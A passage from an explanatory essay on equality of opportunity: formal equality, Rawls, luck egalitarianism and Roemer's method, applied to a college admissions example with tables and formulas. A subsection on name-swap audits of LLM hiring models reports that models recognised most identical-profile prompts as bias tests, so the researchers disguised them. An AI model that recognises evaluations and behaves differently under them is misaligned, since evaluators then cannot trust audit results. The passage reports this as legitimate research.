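| B's high and middle bands, then high scorers from A | 100 | 250 | 287.5 |

Libertarians would let the college choose whether to use group membership to gain the extra 7.5 finishers. Formal-plus requires a correction because the test now underestimates part of group B. Strict formal equality forbids the correction because it would treat two applicants with the same middle mark differently based only on their group.

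A less strict supporter of formal equality faces a difficult choice here between ignoring the sensitive feature and calibrating scores so that the same score means the same chance of success in every group. Arif Khan and colleagues offer both as ways to express formal equality. In the original example the college could do both. Now a middle mark means a 60% chance of success for an applicant from A and an 85% chance for one from B, so the college can calibrate its scores only by taking group membership into account.

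A correction under formal-plus can also be the wrong size. The simplest method is to give everyone in B the same bonus, large enough to lift its middle scorers above A's high scorers. This produces the last row of the table, which reverses the original selection rates of 50% for A and 20% for B. It doesn't reduce the number of finishers, but it gives B's high scorers a bonus even though the test never underestimated them. A more careful correction raises only B's middle scorers and treats high scorers from both groups alike, as the lottery does.

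A deeper problem is that correcting for accuracy can hurt the group it was meant to help. If only 40% of B's middle scorers would finish, the same reasoning would place them behind A's middle scorers whenever the college had room for only some of the middle band. Fishkin proposes bonus points, not deductions. Someone who accepts the bonus but rejects the deduction needs a reason from outside the contest, such as how society has treated group B, because accuracy would support both.

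### Name-swap audits of hiring models

Researchers can easily test one part of formal equality by comparing the responses to pairs of job applications that are identical except for names suggesting different races or sexes. In a well-known experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same test on large language models that can screen job applications.

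These audits detect little besides direct discrimination. The warrior competition would easily pass one, since changing a candidate's name doesn't change his strength. A formal-plus college that inferred applicants' groups from their names would fail, because it deliberately takes group membership into account.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, a total of 24,024 pairs. Each model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. That is more than the gap of 1.6 points that an earlier experiment had found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models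 significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine of them favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. (Two of the nine results disappear after a correction for the number of models tested.)

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias overshot at first and have since become more precise, but they did not test this explanation. They regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment, and it also violates strict formal equality.

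An average gap can hide many decisions that violate formal equality. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the gap of 3.01 points, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences went in opposite directions and so cancelled out in the average. But in each of these pairs, whether a candidate got an interview depended on the name, and formal equality rules out whims as well as prejudice, even if prejudice is worse.

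Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that names had almost no effect in five newer models. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles in hiring, and did the same in lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in hiring callbacks was 0.2 percentage points, with 56% of applicants shortlisted overall. This fits the idea that newer models are more neutral. However, one of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black-sounding names by 1.04 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues, so differences between the audits' materials may also matter.

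Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models detected that they were being tested. When the four applications in a ranking were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked what the request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, and only 2% of answers then mentioned such a test. In these disguised rankings, candidates gained 0.11 places on average from being listed first, which is as irrelevant to their qualifications as their names are. This was at least as much as they gained from any difference in race.

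Names are also a weak signal of race, and a model unaffected by them may still respond to other signals of race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, cites experiments in which language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and others in which a résumé's wording still revealed the applicant's demographic group after researchers had removed identifying details.

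## Applying Rawls's fair equality of opportunity

A college can choose fairly among its applicants even though some of them never had much chance to become qualified. Substantive doctrines of equality of opportunity apply to those earlier chances as well as to the selection. In Williams's warrior society, a reformer who held such a doctrine would start by feeding the poor so that they could grow strong enough to qualify as warriors.

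The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry extends the story to show how much such a reformer might have to change. Once everyone is well fed, rich children still have an advantage because their schools teach swordsmanship. If the state adds these lessons to every school, rich parents can hire private tutors. Some philosophers would require only that every child have a good enough chance of becoming a warrior, but they then need to say what chance is good enough. John Rawls went further and required equal chances for equally talented people.

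### The principle and the two lotteries

Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity has two parts. First, as under formal equality, positions must be open to everyone and go to the best qualified. Second, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. If a surgeon's daughter and a cleaner's daughter are equally gifted and equally keen to become scientists, they should be equally likely to succeed.

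Rawls wrote about class, but disputes about algorithms are usually about race or sex. The first part of the principle already forbids a college from rejecting applicants because they are women. But the second part, read literally, does not cover a school whose teachers underrate girls and put them in weaker classes. Applying the principle to groups A and B therefore means extending it to social disadvantages other than class, as some philosophers propose.

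Rawls described the luck of birth as two lotteries. The social lottery gives people their starting place in society, and the natural lottery gives them their native talents. He thought that nobody deserves their luck in either. *Equality of opportunity and luck* (Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, 2009) gives an example of each kind of luck. In the example of social luck, one of two equally talented and motivated people may do better because of a better-connected family. In the example of natural luck, one fraternal twin may do better because only that twin inherited a special talent.

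Fair equality of opportunity removes only the effects of the social lottery. As *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* explains, it still lets someone with a gift for the law have a better chance of becoming a judge. A separate rule, the difference principle, limits what judges gain from the job by permitting inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. A college that adopts fair equality of opportunity alone applies only half of Rawls's response to luck, because it has no control over the wages of the people it rejects.

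Rawls ranked basic liberties such as free speech first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle. So a society may not restrict free speech to equalise people's chances, or accept unequal chances just because they would raise the incomes of the poor. Rawls did allow one exception, accepting unequal opportunities if the people with fewer opportunities still have better ones than they would under strict equality. Arneson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of privileged entrepreneurs whose head start leads them to create jobs that improve the opportunities of people without it.

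### Does the principle favour the talented?

Richard Arneson criticized this ranking in a 1999 paper. He imagined a society in which the most gifted children of upper-middle-class families have slightly worse prospects than equally gifted children of the very rich. Rawls's ranking seems to require the government to close that gap before it spends anything on raising the incomes of the poorest, even though closing it would not help people with little talent. Arneson concluded that Rawls puts fairness to the talented above fairness to the worst-off, which is odd because Rawls also held that nobody deserves their talents.

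*In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* answers that hiring the best qualified people is different from holding that talented people deserve better lives. A society could hire the best candidate for every job and pay everyone the same. The paper also draws on Thomas Pogge's distinction between two kinds of priority. On the more moderate reading, Rawls's ranking of principles describes a just society but does not fix the order in which an unjust society must carry out its reforms. If poverty is severe and the gap in opportunities is small, the government may tackle poverty first.

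The moderate reading makes Rawls's view much more reasonable, but it concedes a lot to Arneson. Real governments have to choose between opportunity and income in societies that are not yet just. On this reading, an official who has money for tutoring or higher benefits, but not both, can't decide simply by consulting Rawls's ranking of opportunity above income.

Rawlsians also need a reason to rank opportunity above income. One argument is that challenging work lets people develop their abilities, which matters more than what they can buy. Arneson replies in his entry that if such work is so valuable, everyone should have a real chance of it, whereas Rawls's principle guarantees only equal chances for the equally gifted. Loi (2013), in *Taking Self-Realization Seriously*, argues that self-realisation supports the difference principle more directly than it supports fair equality of opportunity.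 Gomberg thinks the division between highly trained and less skilled work, which Rawls took for granted, stunts many children's abilities, and that equal opportunity would require abolishing it.

A more promising defence is that fair opportunity protects people's standing as equal citizens. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* uses the example of Jackie Robinson, the Black player who broke the colour bar in major league baseball. His arrival was a gain for justice even if it did nothing for the incomes of the poorest Americans. This defence also explains why skin colour matters and toe size does not, since only skin colour has affected people's social standing. But it supports removing degrading barriers better than it supports exactly equal chances, since an upper-middle-class child whose chances are slightly worse than those of the very rich hardly seems a second-class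 citizen.

Arneson also thought the principle was too weak in one respect, because it allows willingness to affect people's prospects even though upbringing shapes willingness. Suppose a society teaches girls that ambitious careers are unladylike. Women and men with the same talent and ambition might have equal prospects, yet few women would have the ambition. Arneson suggested also requiring that bigotry not distort the upbringing that forms people's ambitions. Rawls's defenders reply that the principle already covers this, because Rawls was concerned with social institutions partly for their influence on people's aims. Neither version would help the college spot the problem in its records, which cover only the 1,000 people who applied and leave out girls who didn't apply because they had learned at school that the course was not for them.

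### Families and native talent

Children's prospects also depend on their parents. Some parents read to their children every night and others don't, which affects how much the children gain from school. Rawls accepted that his principle could not be fully achieved while families exist. He asked whether the family should be abolished, and admitted that equal opportunity, taken by itself, "inclines in this direction".

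One reply is that the freedom to raise one's children is a basic liberty, and so ranks above equal opportunity. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend a narrower freedom, which protects activities essential to a close relationship between parent and child, such as bedtime stories, even if these give some children an advantage. Expensive private schools are not essential to that relationship, so parents would need some other justification for using them.

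Arneson's entry points out that society could instead leave parents alone and offset the advantages they give their children. Whenever rich parents paid for a tutor, public agencies would provide equivalent help to other children with the same talent. Taken literally, this would require officials to match the most generous parents in the country and to know a great deal about what happens in people's homes. Arneson concedes that the cost would be enormous. A rougher version is much more practical, because a government can spend far more on educating poor children without monitoring anyone's parents.

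Another problem is that nobody can observe native talent. A test measures talent that schooling has already developed. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a tall, athletic person who has never played basketball. They may have more native talent than an experienced player, but no sensible team would pick them first. The two parts of Rawls's principle therefore seem to need different kinds of talent, since choosing the best qualified depends on developed talent and a fair chance to become qualified depends on native talent. Even native talent may reflect social class, because a mother's poor diet during pregnancy can affect the talent her child is born with.

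Arneson adds that which of two children is more talented may depend on the school. Suppose Smith would earn more after a relaxed education and Jones after an intensive one. If responding well to a particular kind of schooling is a talent, Smith and Jones have different talents, and the principle does not determine which school to build. To remedy this, Arneson would require that people with similar capacities to learn not end up too far apart.

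Supporters can avoid measuring individuals by assuming that talent and willingness are spread equally across the groups. If so, a large gap in results is evidence of unequal chances. But the college cannot use its test marks to check this assumption, because schooling has already affected the marks.

### The economists' formula

Economists have a general formula that can express Rawls's principle. Lefranc and colleagues divide the causes of a person's result into circumstances c, effort e and luck. Equality of opportunity holds if, for every level of effort and every pair of circumstances c and c′,

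F(y | c, e) = F(y | c′, e)

Here F(y | c, e) is the share of people with circumstances c and effort e whose result is y or lower. The distribution of results at each level of effort must therefore be the same for people of all circumstances. Two people who made the same effort may still get different results by luck, provided that luck favours no circumstances over others. For example, a lottery among equally good applicants would satisfy the formula.

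Lefranc and colleagues leave open what counts as effort. The formula expresses Rawls's principle only if effort includes talent and ability as well as willingness. Heidari and colleagues call the formula Rawlsian equality of opportunity, apply it to the benefit that people get from a model's decisions, and derive equalised odds from it. They also require that circumstances do not affect effort, which is a demanding condition.

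The verdict on the course depends on what e stands for. If e is the test band, the college's original rule satisfies the formula, because in both groups it admits everyone in the high band and nobody else.

Now let e stand for native talent and willingness. Suppose these are spread equally across the two groups, and B has lower marks only because it had worse schools. With A's schooling, 250 members of B would have reached the high band, including the 100 who did. Among people with that much talent and willingness, the rule admits all 250 from A but only 100 of the 250 from B, so it fails the formula badly. Heidari and colleagues' condition rules out using the test band as e here, because the schools affected the marks.

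Equal results overall would not prove equal opportunity either. Lefranc and colleagues show this with an example in which effort is low or high, luck is good or bad, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Circumstances | Results with low effort | Results with high effort |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Second group | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |

In both groups, a quarter of people get each result from 1 to 4. But people who make little effort do better on average in the second group than in the first, while people who make a lot of effort do worse. A college could likewise admit both groups at the same rate and still treat equally talented people differently.

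### One decision or a lifetime

Arif Khan and colleagues think it is a mistake to turn Rawls's principle into a test of a single decision. Rawls meant it to regulate institutions, and it concerns people's chances over their whole lives. Before a contest, privileged people can turn their advantages into qualifications. After it, the winners get training and experience that help them win the next one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this process "discrimination laundering". A test applied only at the moment of decision would miss most of it.

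Arif Khan and colleagues nevertheless apply Rawls to admissions in what they present as a modern reinterpretation. They imagine two applicants, Alice and Bob, from different groups. Alice's group has much lower test scores because of its circumstances, but she and Bob are at the same percentile within their own groups. Arif Khan and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally talented, so the college should admit both. But Alice will probably have to work much harder than Bob to do well, so the college should also give her extra support, such as tutoring and a scholarship. This reading corrects for what held Alice back before this contest, and it is also forward-looking because it aims to give her and Bob equal prospects in the next one.

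The proposal assumes that talent is spread equally across the groups. It also fits poorly with the first part of Rawls's principle, because Alice may take a place from someone in Bob's group who has a higher mark and is better qualified today. This is easier to accept for a course, which people take to gain qualifications, than for a surgeon's job. Arif Khan and colleagues themselves recommend the approach for critical developmental opportunities.

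In the course example, the college would admit the top 35% of each group. Each group would get 175 places, as under equal outcomes, and 75 of group B's places would go to middle scorers. Suppose tutoring raised these 75 students' chance of finishing from 60% to 80%.

| Policy | Places, A | Places, B | Expected finishers, A | Expected finishers, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 250 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 280 |
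| Top 35% of each group, no tutoring | 175 | 175 | 140 | 125 | 265 |
| Top 35% of each group, with tutoring | 175 | 175 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Equally good schools, then a lottery among high scorers | 175 | 175 | 140 | 140 | 280 |

The tutoring makes up for the 15 finishers the college would otherwise lose, but it costs money and may not work this well.

The last row shows what would happen if B's schools became as good as A's, as Rawls's principle requires. Each group would have 250 high scorers, so the college would have 500 high scorers for 350 places. A lottery would give each of them a 70% chance of a place, and the college would not need to know anyone's group. (The finishers and places in this row are averages over many lotteries.) Better schools do not create more places on the course, so group A would still lose 75 places even though none of its members had become less qualified.

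School reform would come too late for the 150 current applicants from B who would have reached the high band with better teaching. If they are the 150 who now have middle marks, the forward-looking policy would admit half of them.

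## Applying luck egalitarianism: comparing effort among people of like circumstance

Under Rawls's principle, naturally talented people still have better prospects, although they didn't choose their talents any more than they chose their parents. Luck egalitarians object to this because they hold that an inequality is fair if it results from choices people are responsible for, and unfair if it results from luck they could not have avoided. On this view, a slow learner who works as hard as a quick one has a complaint if she ends up worse off, even if they went to the same school.

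Luck egalitarians usually judge equality over whole lives. As the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality of opportunity explains, they can accept that someone has a poor chance of getting a particular job if her overall prospects are as good as other people's. A college that applies the doctrine to one course deals with only a small part of its applicants' lives.

### Brute luck and option luck

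Ronald Dworkin called the results of gambles that people take deliberately and could have declined "option luck", and all other luck "brute luck". An essay in Boston Review gives the example of a truck that runs a red light. Someone it hits on a pedestrian crossing has bad brute luck, while a jaywalker it hits has bad option luck, because he took a risk. Luck egalitarians want to remove the effects of brute luck, and most versions of their view leave the effects of option luck alone.

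Dworkin wanted people to have equal resources and then to live with the results of their own preferences. Resources include health and talent, which no government can share out, so he proposed a tax modelled on insurance. As course notes from Pomona College explain it, we imagine people who do not know whether they were born with a disabling condition, and ask what insurance they would buy. The government then charges everyone the average premium in tax and pays the benefit to those who have the condition.

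Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, argued that people care about resources because of the welfare they bring. He pictured each person at the start of adult life facing a tree of choices, where each choice leads to possible outcomes and further choices. People have equal opportunity for welfare if the most prudent path through the tree has the same expected welfare for everyone, as does the second most prudent, and so on. People must also be equally able to find and follow a good path, or those who are less able must have better options to make up for it.

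In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) argued that both resources and welfare matter. He imagined a man whose legs are paralysed and whose arms move unusually well but hurt badly afterwards. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair even if he were very cheerful, so they care about more than welfare. They would also pay for medicine to stop the pain, although he can move his arms easily, so they care about more than abilities. Cohen concluded that egalitarians should aim to remove every kind of "involuntary disadvantage".

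Equal chances do not satisfy someone who wants to remove brute luck. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson discussed Brian Barry's story of a class-divided society in which nurses secretly swap babies at random. Every baby has the same prospects until the swap, but some then grow up poor through no choice of their own. Arneson thought this society far from just, but more just than it would be without the swaps. A lottery for college places has the same defect, because the losers did nothing to deserve losing.

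Option luck is open to a similar objection. If two people with equal wealth gamble against each other, one becomes rich and the other poor even though they made the same choice. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, argues that people should never be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky. Defenders of option luck can answer that both gamblers knew the risk and preferred it to keeping what they had. That answer is weaker when people have no reasonable alternative. In an example from the Stanford entry, Miriam takes a badly paid job instead of going to university because her mother urgently needs expensive medicine. She chose the job, but it would be harsh to call her low earnings the result of a gamble.

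### Roemer's method

The economist John Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity: A progress report*, proposed a way to apply the doctrine without investigating each person's choices. It has four steps:

1. List the circumstances, for which society does not hold people accountable. (People disagree about what belongs on the list.)
2. Put everyone who shares the same circumstances into one type.
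3. Rank the members of each type by effort. Someone at rank 0.7 has made more effort than 70% of the people of her type.
4. Choose the policy that brings the benefits of people at the same rank in different types as close together as possible, by raising the lowest of them.

Roemer uses rank because the usual amount of effort differs between types. Suppose effort ranges evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type, but it exceeds the effort of only a quarter of the advantaged type. Roemer argues that no individual is accountable for the difference between the two ranges, because it is a fact about the types, and that we should therefore compare people's effort only with that of others who faced the same circumstances.

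Let v_t(p, φ) be the benefit that policy φ gives to someone at rank p in type t. Ideally this benefit would be the same for all types at every rank. Since one policy can rarely achieve that, Roemer's compromise is to

choose φ to maximise ∫₀¹ min_t v_t(p, φ) dp

At each rank, the minimum is the benefit of the worst-off type, and the integral averages these minimums over all ranks. The formula gives priority to the worst-off type among people of equal rank, but adds up benefits across different ranks. It therefore falls between utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's benefits, and a rule that considers only the worst-off individual.

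Nobody can observe effort directly, so Roemer assumes that more effort always brings a better result and that anything not on the list of circumstances counts as effort. Ranking people within a type by their results then also ranks them by effort, so a college can use an applicant's mark to determine her effort rank within her type.

### The method applied to the course

Suppose the college lists group membership as the only circumstance and treats a place as the benefit. It ranks applicants by their exact marks, and we can assume that within a band these don't affect the chance of finishing. If it admits everyone above a cut-off in each group, Roemer's formula equals the smaller of the two groups' selection rates, because at any rank below that top share, at least one group gets nothing. With 350 places and two groups of 500, the smaller rate is highest when both are 35%. The college therefore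 admits the top 35% of each group, or 175 people from each.

An applicant from A at the 60th percentile of her group is in the high band and has an 80% chance of finishing. The college rejects her and admits an applicant from B at the 70th percentile of that group, who is in the middle band and has a 60% chance. A supporter of Roemer would tell the rejected applicant that the other did better than 70% of those who faced the same obstacles, whereas she did better than only 60% of those who shared her advantages. She can reply that the college is choosing students, not rewarding effort, and that it expects 265 finishers under this rule when it could expect 280.

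With fixed places and one cut-off rank, the method always produces statistical parity between types, because by definition the same share of every type ranks above the cut-off. Marks determine who gets in from each group, but not how many. Arif Khan and colleagues reached the same 175 places each from Rawls's principle by assuming that talent is equally spread across the groups. Roemer doesn't need that assumption because he treats any difference between the groups as circumstance. Under his method, therefore, a group's lower average interest in a subject can never justify a lower selection rate. Someone who thinks groups may freely differ in their interests has to reject the use of rank, at least for the part of the gap that comes from those interests.

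The result also depends on which benefit the college equalises. If at each rank it equalises the chance of finishing instead of the chance of getting a place, A gets about 164 places and B about 186, as under maximin.

### How the choice of types changes the answer

The college may decide that having a parent who went to university is also a circumstance. Suppose its applicants divide as follows.

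| Type | High | Middle | Low | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, graduate parent | 190 | 80 | 30 | 300 |
| A, no graduate parent | 60 | 70 | 70 | 200 |
| B, graduate parent | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| B, no graduate parent | 40 | 120 | 240 | 400 |

Admitting the top 35% of each type gives different results for different lists of circumstances. (The row for parents' education assumes that, among applicants with the same parental education and band, exact marks are similar in both groups.)

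| Circumstances listed | Places, A | Places, B | Expected finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 100 | 280 |
| Group | 175 | 175 | 265 |
| Parents' education | about 207 | about 143 | 258 |
| Group and parents' education | 175 | 175 | 258 |

If the college lists only parents' education as a circumstance, the gap between the groups narrows but does not close. If it lists only group membership, each group gets 175 places, and all 60 high scorers from B with a graduate parent get in. Listing both keeps the totals at 175, but the college admits only 35 of those 60 and gives more places to people from B whose parents did not go to university.

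Roemer found a similar effect in a study with the labour economist Julian Betts. They calculated how the United States would have needed to divide its school budget of the late 1960s, about $2,500 per pupil in 1989 dollars, to equalise young men's earning opportunities. When they defined types by parents' education, the calculation gave $5,360 to each pupil whose parents had the least schooling and $1,110 to each pupil whose parents had the most. Black men made up 38.1% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers, and this policy would have reduced their share only to 35.3%.

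Betts and Roemer then defined types by race as well as parental education. Spending per pupil rose to $8,840 for Black pupils with less educated parents and $16,260 for those with better educated parents, while white pupils in the same two groups received $2,610 and $679. Black pupils with better educated parents received the most partly because there were few of them, so helping them cost little, and partly because extra spending seemed to do very little for the earnings of other Black pupils. This policy would have lowered the average wage by 2% relative to equal spending, while the policy that ignored race would have raised it by 2.6%.

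The method counts any circumstance the college leaves off the list as effort. An applicant who was ill on test day, or who spent her evenings nursing a parent, gets a low rank and appears not to have tried. Roemer calls this politically conservative, because it gives disadvantaged types less compensation than they are due. In the college's case, it can also send compensation to the wrong people. A member of B with an expensive private tutor ranks near the top of her group, and the method counts the tutor's help as her own effort.

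Natural talent is a particularly important omission for luck egalitarians. In a study of income taxes, Roemer and his colleagues first defined types by parents' education. They found that the best marginal tax rate for equalizing opportunity in the Netherlands was about 47%, so the country's actual rate of 53% redistributed too much. When they added to the definition whether a person's IQ was above average, the best rate rose to 70%, which meant the actual rate redistributed too little.

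A longer list of circumstances can leave too few applicants in each type to compare. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 possible types, which is more than the college has applicants. If every applicant is the only one of her type, ranking within types is meaningless, and the method can only give everyone the same chance. Arneson makes a related point about free will. If nobody is responsible for anything they do, equal opportunity for welfare becomes the same as equal welfare.

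The college must also decide whom to rank. Suppose A has 1,000 school leavers and B has 2,000, and in each group the 500 who made the most effort apply. The average applicant from B is at the 87.5th percentile of her whole type, while the average applicant from A is at the 75th. If the college ranked people against all school leavers of their type, it would admit the top 11.7% of each type, or about 117 people from A and 233 from B.

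### Compensation and reward

Fleurbaey and other economists distinguish two aims that luck egalitarians tend to treat as one. Compensation requires that people who make the same effort get the same result, whatever their circumstances. Reward requires that people in the same circumstances receive the same help, so that those who work harder keep the full benefit of their extra effort. These aims conflict when good circumstances make effort more productive.

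Suppose an hour of study adds two points to a student's mark in group A but only one in group B, because group A has better teachers. In each group, half the students study for 20 hours and half for 40.

| Hours of study | Mark, A | Mark, B | Bonus B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

No set of bonuses can satisfy both compensation and reward. Compensation requires a bonus of 20 points for the members of B who studied for 20 hours and 40 points for those who studied for 40 hours, whereas reward requires the same bonus for everyone in B.

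Fleurbaey works with two compromises. Under conditional equality, the college picks a reference level of effort and equalises results only for people at that level. If it picks 20 hours, everyone in B gets 20 extra points, and B's hardest workers still end up 20 points behind A's. Under egalitarian equivalence, the college picks reference circumstances and gives each person the result her effort would have produced under those circumstances, adjusted up or down by the same amount for everyone. If the reference is A's teaching, equal effort earns equal marks, but the college gives more help to those who studied more.

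Roemer's method favours compensation, since it equalises results at each rank. The method itself gives the college no reason to reward effort. If a place is the only benefit, admitting the bottom 35% of each group would score as well on the formula as admitting the top 35%, and so would a lottery among all 1,000 applicants. The college has to justify preferring high-ranked applicants in some other way, for example by showing that they are more likely to finish.

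Philosophers also disagree about how much to reward effort. Rawls was reluctant to reward it at all, since nobody can separate it from talent and upbringing. Cohen objected that this difficulty hardly justifies giving no reward rather than a partial one. The same difficulty arises for people at the top of each type. Someone may rank high in group B because of an energetic temperament they never chose, in which case the method rewards brute luck.

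### Judging before or after effort is known

Roemer's main formula compares people at the same rank, so it judges a policy after effort is known. In a footnote he gives an alternative that judges it before, by averaging the benefits within each type and then raising the lowest average:

choose φ to maximise min_t ∫₀¹ v_t(p, φ) dp

Roemer had no strong preference between the two formulas, but they can score the same policy very differently. Suppose the college admits the top 175 applicants from A and chooses 175 from B by lottery. Before anyone knows how hard they will work, members of both groups have a 35% chance of a place, so this policy scores as well on the alternative formula as admitting the top 35% of each group. It looks much worse once effort is known, because the hardest-working applicant in A is certain of a place, while the hardest-working applicant in B still has only a 35%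 chance. On the main formula, the policy scores 0.12, compared with 0.35 for admitting the top 35% of each group. Statistical parity does not distinguish the two policies, since both admit 35% of each group.

Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, take the approach of judging before effort is known. They start from a list of conditions on how a planner should rank societies, such as approving whenever the prospects of two types move closer together, and derive a measure of welfare from them:

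V = −(1/θ) ln( Σ q(s) e^(−θU(s)) )

Here q(s) is the share of the population in type s, U(s) is the average log income in that type, and θ is the planner's aversion to unequal opportunities. V approaches the ordinary average across the population as θ approaches zero, and the welfare of the worst-off type as θ grows.

In their example, 20% of people have rich parents and a 90% chance of earning $2 instead of $1. The other 80% have poor parents and a 40% chance, so half the population earns each amount. In a second society, everyone has a 50% chance. When θ is close to zero, the planner values both societies as much as one in which everyone earns $1.41. When θ is 5, the society with equal chances is still worth $1.41, but the first is worth $1.37.

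The college could use the same formula by letting U(s) be the share of a group's applicants who would get in and finish. It would keep its original rule for θ below about 1.2. At θ = 3 it would give A about 199 places and B about 151, and at θ of about 9.6 it would give them 175 each. So the formula can support almost any split between the original rule and equal finishers, depending on how much the college dislikes unequal opportunities.

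Wienand and colleagues found the same sensitivity in American data. They defined types by parents' income and compared cohorts born in each decade from the 1940s to the 1980s, as well as different regions. Children's incomes depended much more on their parents' incomes in the 1960s cohort than in the 1950s cohort, but with a low, still plausible θ, welfare did not fall correspondingly. Few comparisons between cohorts or regions gave the same ranking for all reasonable values of θ.

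One of Wienand and colleagues' conditions is controversial when types are social groups. It requires the planner to be indifferent if two types of equal size swap prospects. If type A had been ahead of type B for generations, putting B ahead by the same amount would not count as an improvement. They acknowledge that this excludes some plausible egalitarian views, but they set out to judge individuals' opportunities, not the fortunes of families over time.

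### Anderson's objections

Anderson (1999), herself an egalitarian, made the best-known attack on luck egalitarianism in *What Is the Point of Equality?* She argued that egalitarians should try to end oppression and create a society in which people live as equals. In her view, luck egalitarians instead tried to correct a "cosmic injustice" in the distribution of luck, and the result was disrespectful to the people it was supposed to help.

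Her first complaint is that luck egalitarians abandon the imprudent. If a driver declines to buy insurance and is badly hurt in a crash, his injuries are bad option luck, so justice seems not to require anyone to help him. Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that none of the philosophers she criticises would leave him to die. Dworkin favoured a public health scheme, and several others supported compulsory insurance or a basic income. Knight would treat the driver and charge him if he could afford it. This policy is sensible, but Knight admits that luck egalitarianism here "gives way to urgent need", so some other principle must justify the treatment.

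Arneson's reply, *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), defends an unusual version of the doctrine. He had suggested in his 1995 postscript that justice might give extra weight both to people who are badly off and to people who are more deserving. On such a view, the driver's carelessness weakens his claim but does not cancel it, because he is still badly off.

Anderson also pointed out that people who give up paid work to look after children or sick relatives have chosen to be poorer. A luck egalitarian who accepts what the market pays for that choice as fair would treat them like people who chose to be idle. Knight concedes that luck egalitarians had neglected this problem. He proposes paying carers more than the market does, since everyone benefits from their work. The college faces a small version of the same problem with the applicant who nursed a parent, and can solve it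 only by learning about her caring work and assigning her to a different type.

Anderson thinks luck egalitarianism insults people with bad brute luck. The state helps them because it has judged them inferior in talent or looks, which she thinks expresses contemptuous pity. Knight answers that someone who helps another because of bad luck has no reason to feel superior, since the luck could have been reversed. He adds that the state should withhold compensation if the stigma would do more harm than the money does good. That protects people from humiliation, but it denies help to those whose misfortune others look down on most.

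Anderson also objects that a state applying the doctrine must make intrusive judgements about how responsible people are for their problems. This objection applies less to Roemer's method than to a case-by-case inquiry, because the college needs to know only an applicant's type and mark. But the college must ask another personal question for each circumstance it adds to the list, and a student from B may dislike learning that she got in because she did well for someone of her background.

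Anderson's alternative, democratic equality, guarantees everyone who obeys the law the means to live as a free and equal citizen, however they came to need help. On her view, the college has no reason to measure effort, and the gap between 50% and 20% matters only if it helps to keep members of B in an inferior position in society. Knight objects that once everyone has the guaranteed minimum, democratic equality permits large inequalities that nobody chose, including those children inherit from their parents.

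## Sorting features into circumstance and effort

Roemer's method needs a list of circumstances, and the economists' formula for equality of opportunity needs a measure of effort. Neither helps the college decide which features count as circumstances and which as effort. That decision affects admissions under Roemer's method, which gives group B 100 places if the list of circumstances is empty and 175 if it includes group membership.

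### Control, identification and democratic choice

Cohen counts a disadvantage as a circumstance if it is outside the person's control, meaning that they could not have avoided it and could not overcome it now. In one of his examples, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing. Photography is expensive and fishing is cheap, so Paul has a much less enjoyable life on the same income. If Paul could not help acquiring his taste, Cohen would compensate him.

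Dworkin would hold Paul responsible for his love of photography, as long as Paul is glad to have it. He thinks people are responsible for the tastes and ambitions they identify with, even if they never chose them, because it would be strange for Paul to regard his own passion as bad luck. Dworkin treats a craving that someone wishes he didn't have more like a handicap.

Cohen's rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how much control people really have, and Cohen accepted that his view leads into the problem of free will. Identification is easier to check, since we can ask people whether they endorse their preferences. But people often come to endorse whatever their upbringing allowed. For example, a girl whose teachers steered her away from physics may sincerely prefer literature.

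Roemer lets each society decide politically what goes on the list of circumstances, so two societies may reasonably hold people accountable for different things. This lets a government act without first solving the problem of free will. But a conscientious voter still needs something like Cohen's or Dworkin's rule to decide how to vote, and a prejudiced majority could leave race off the list.

### Four hard features

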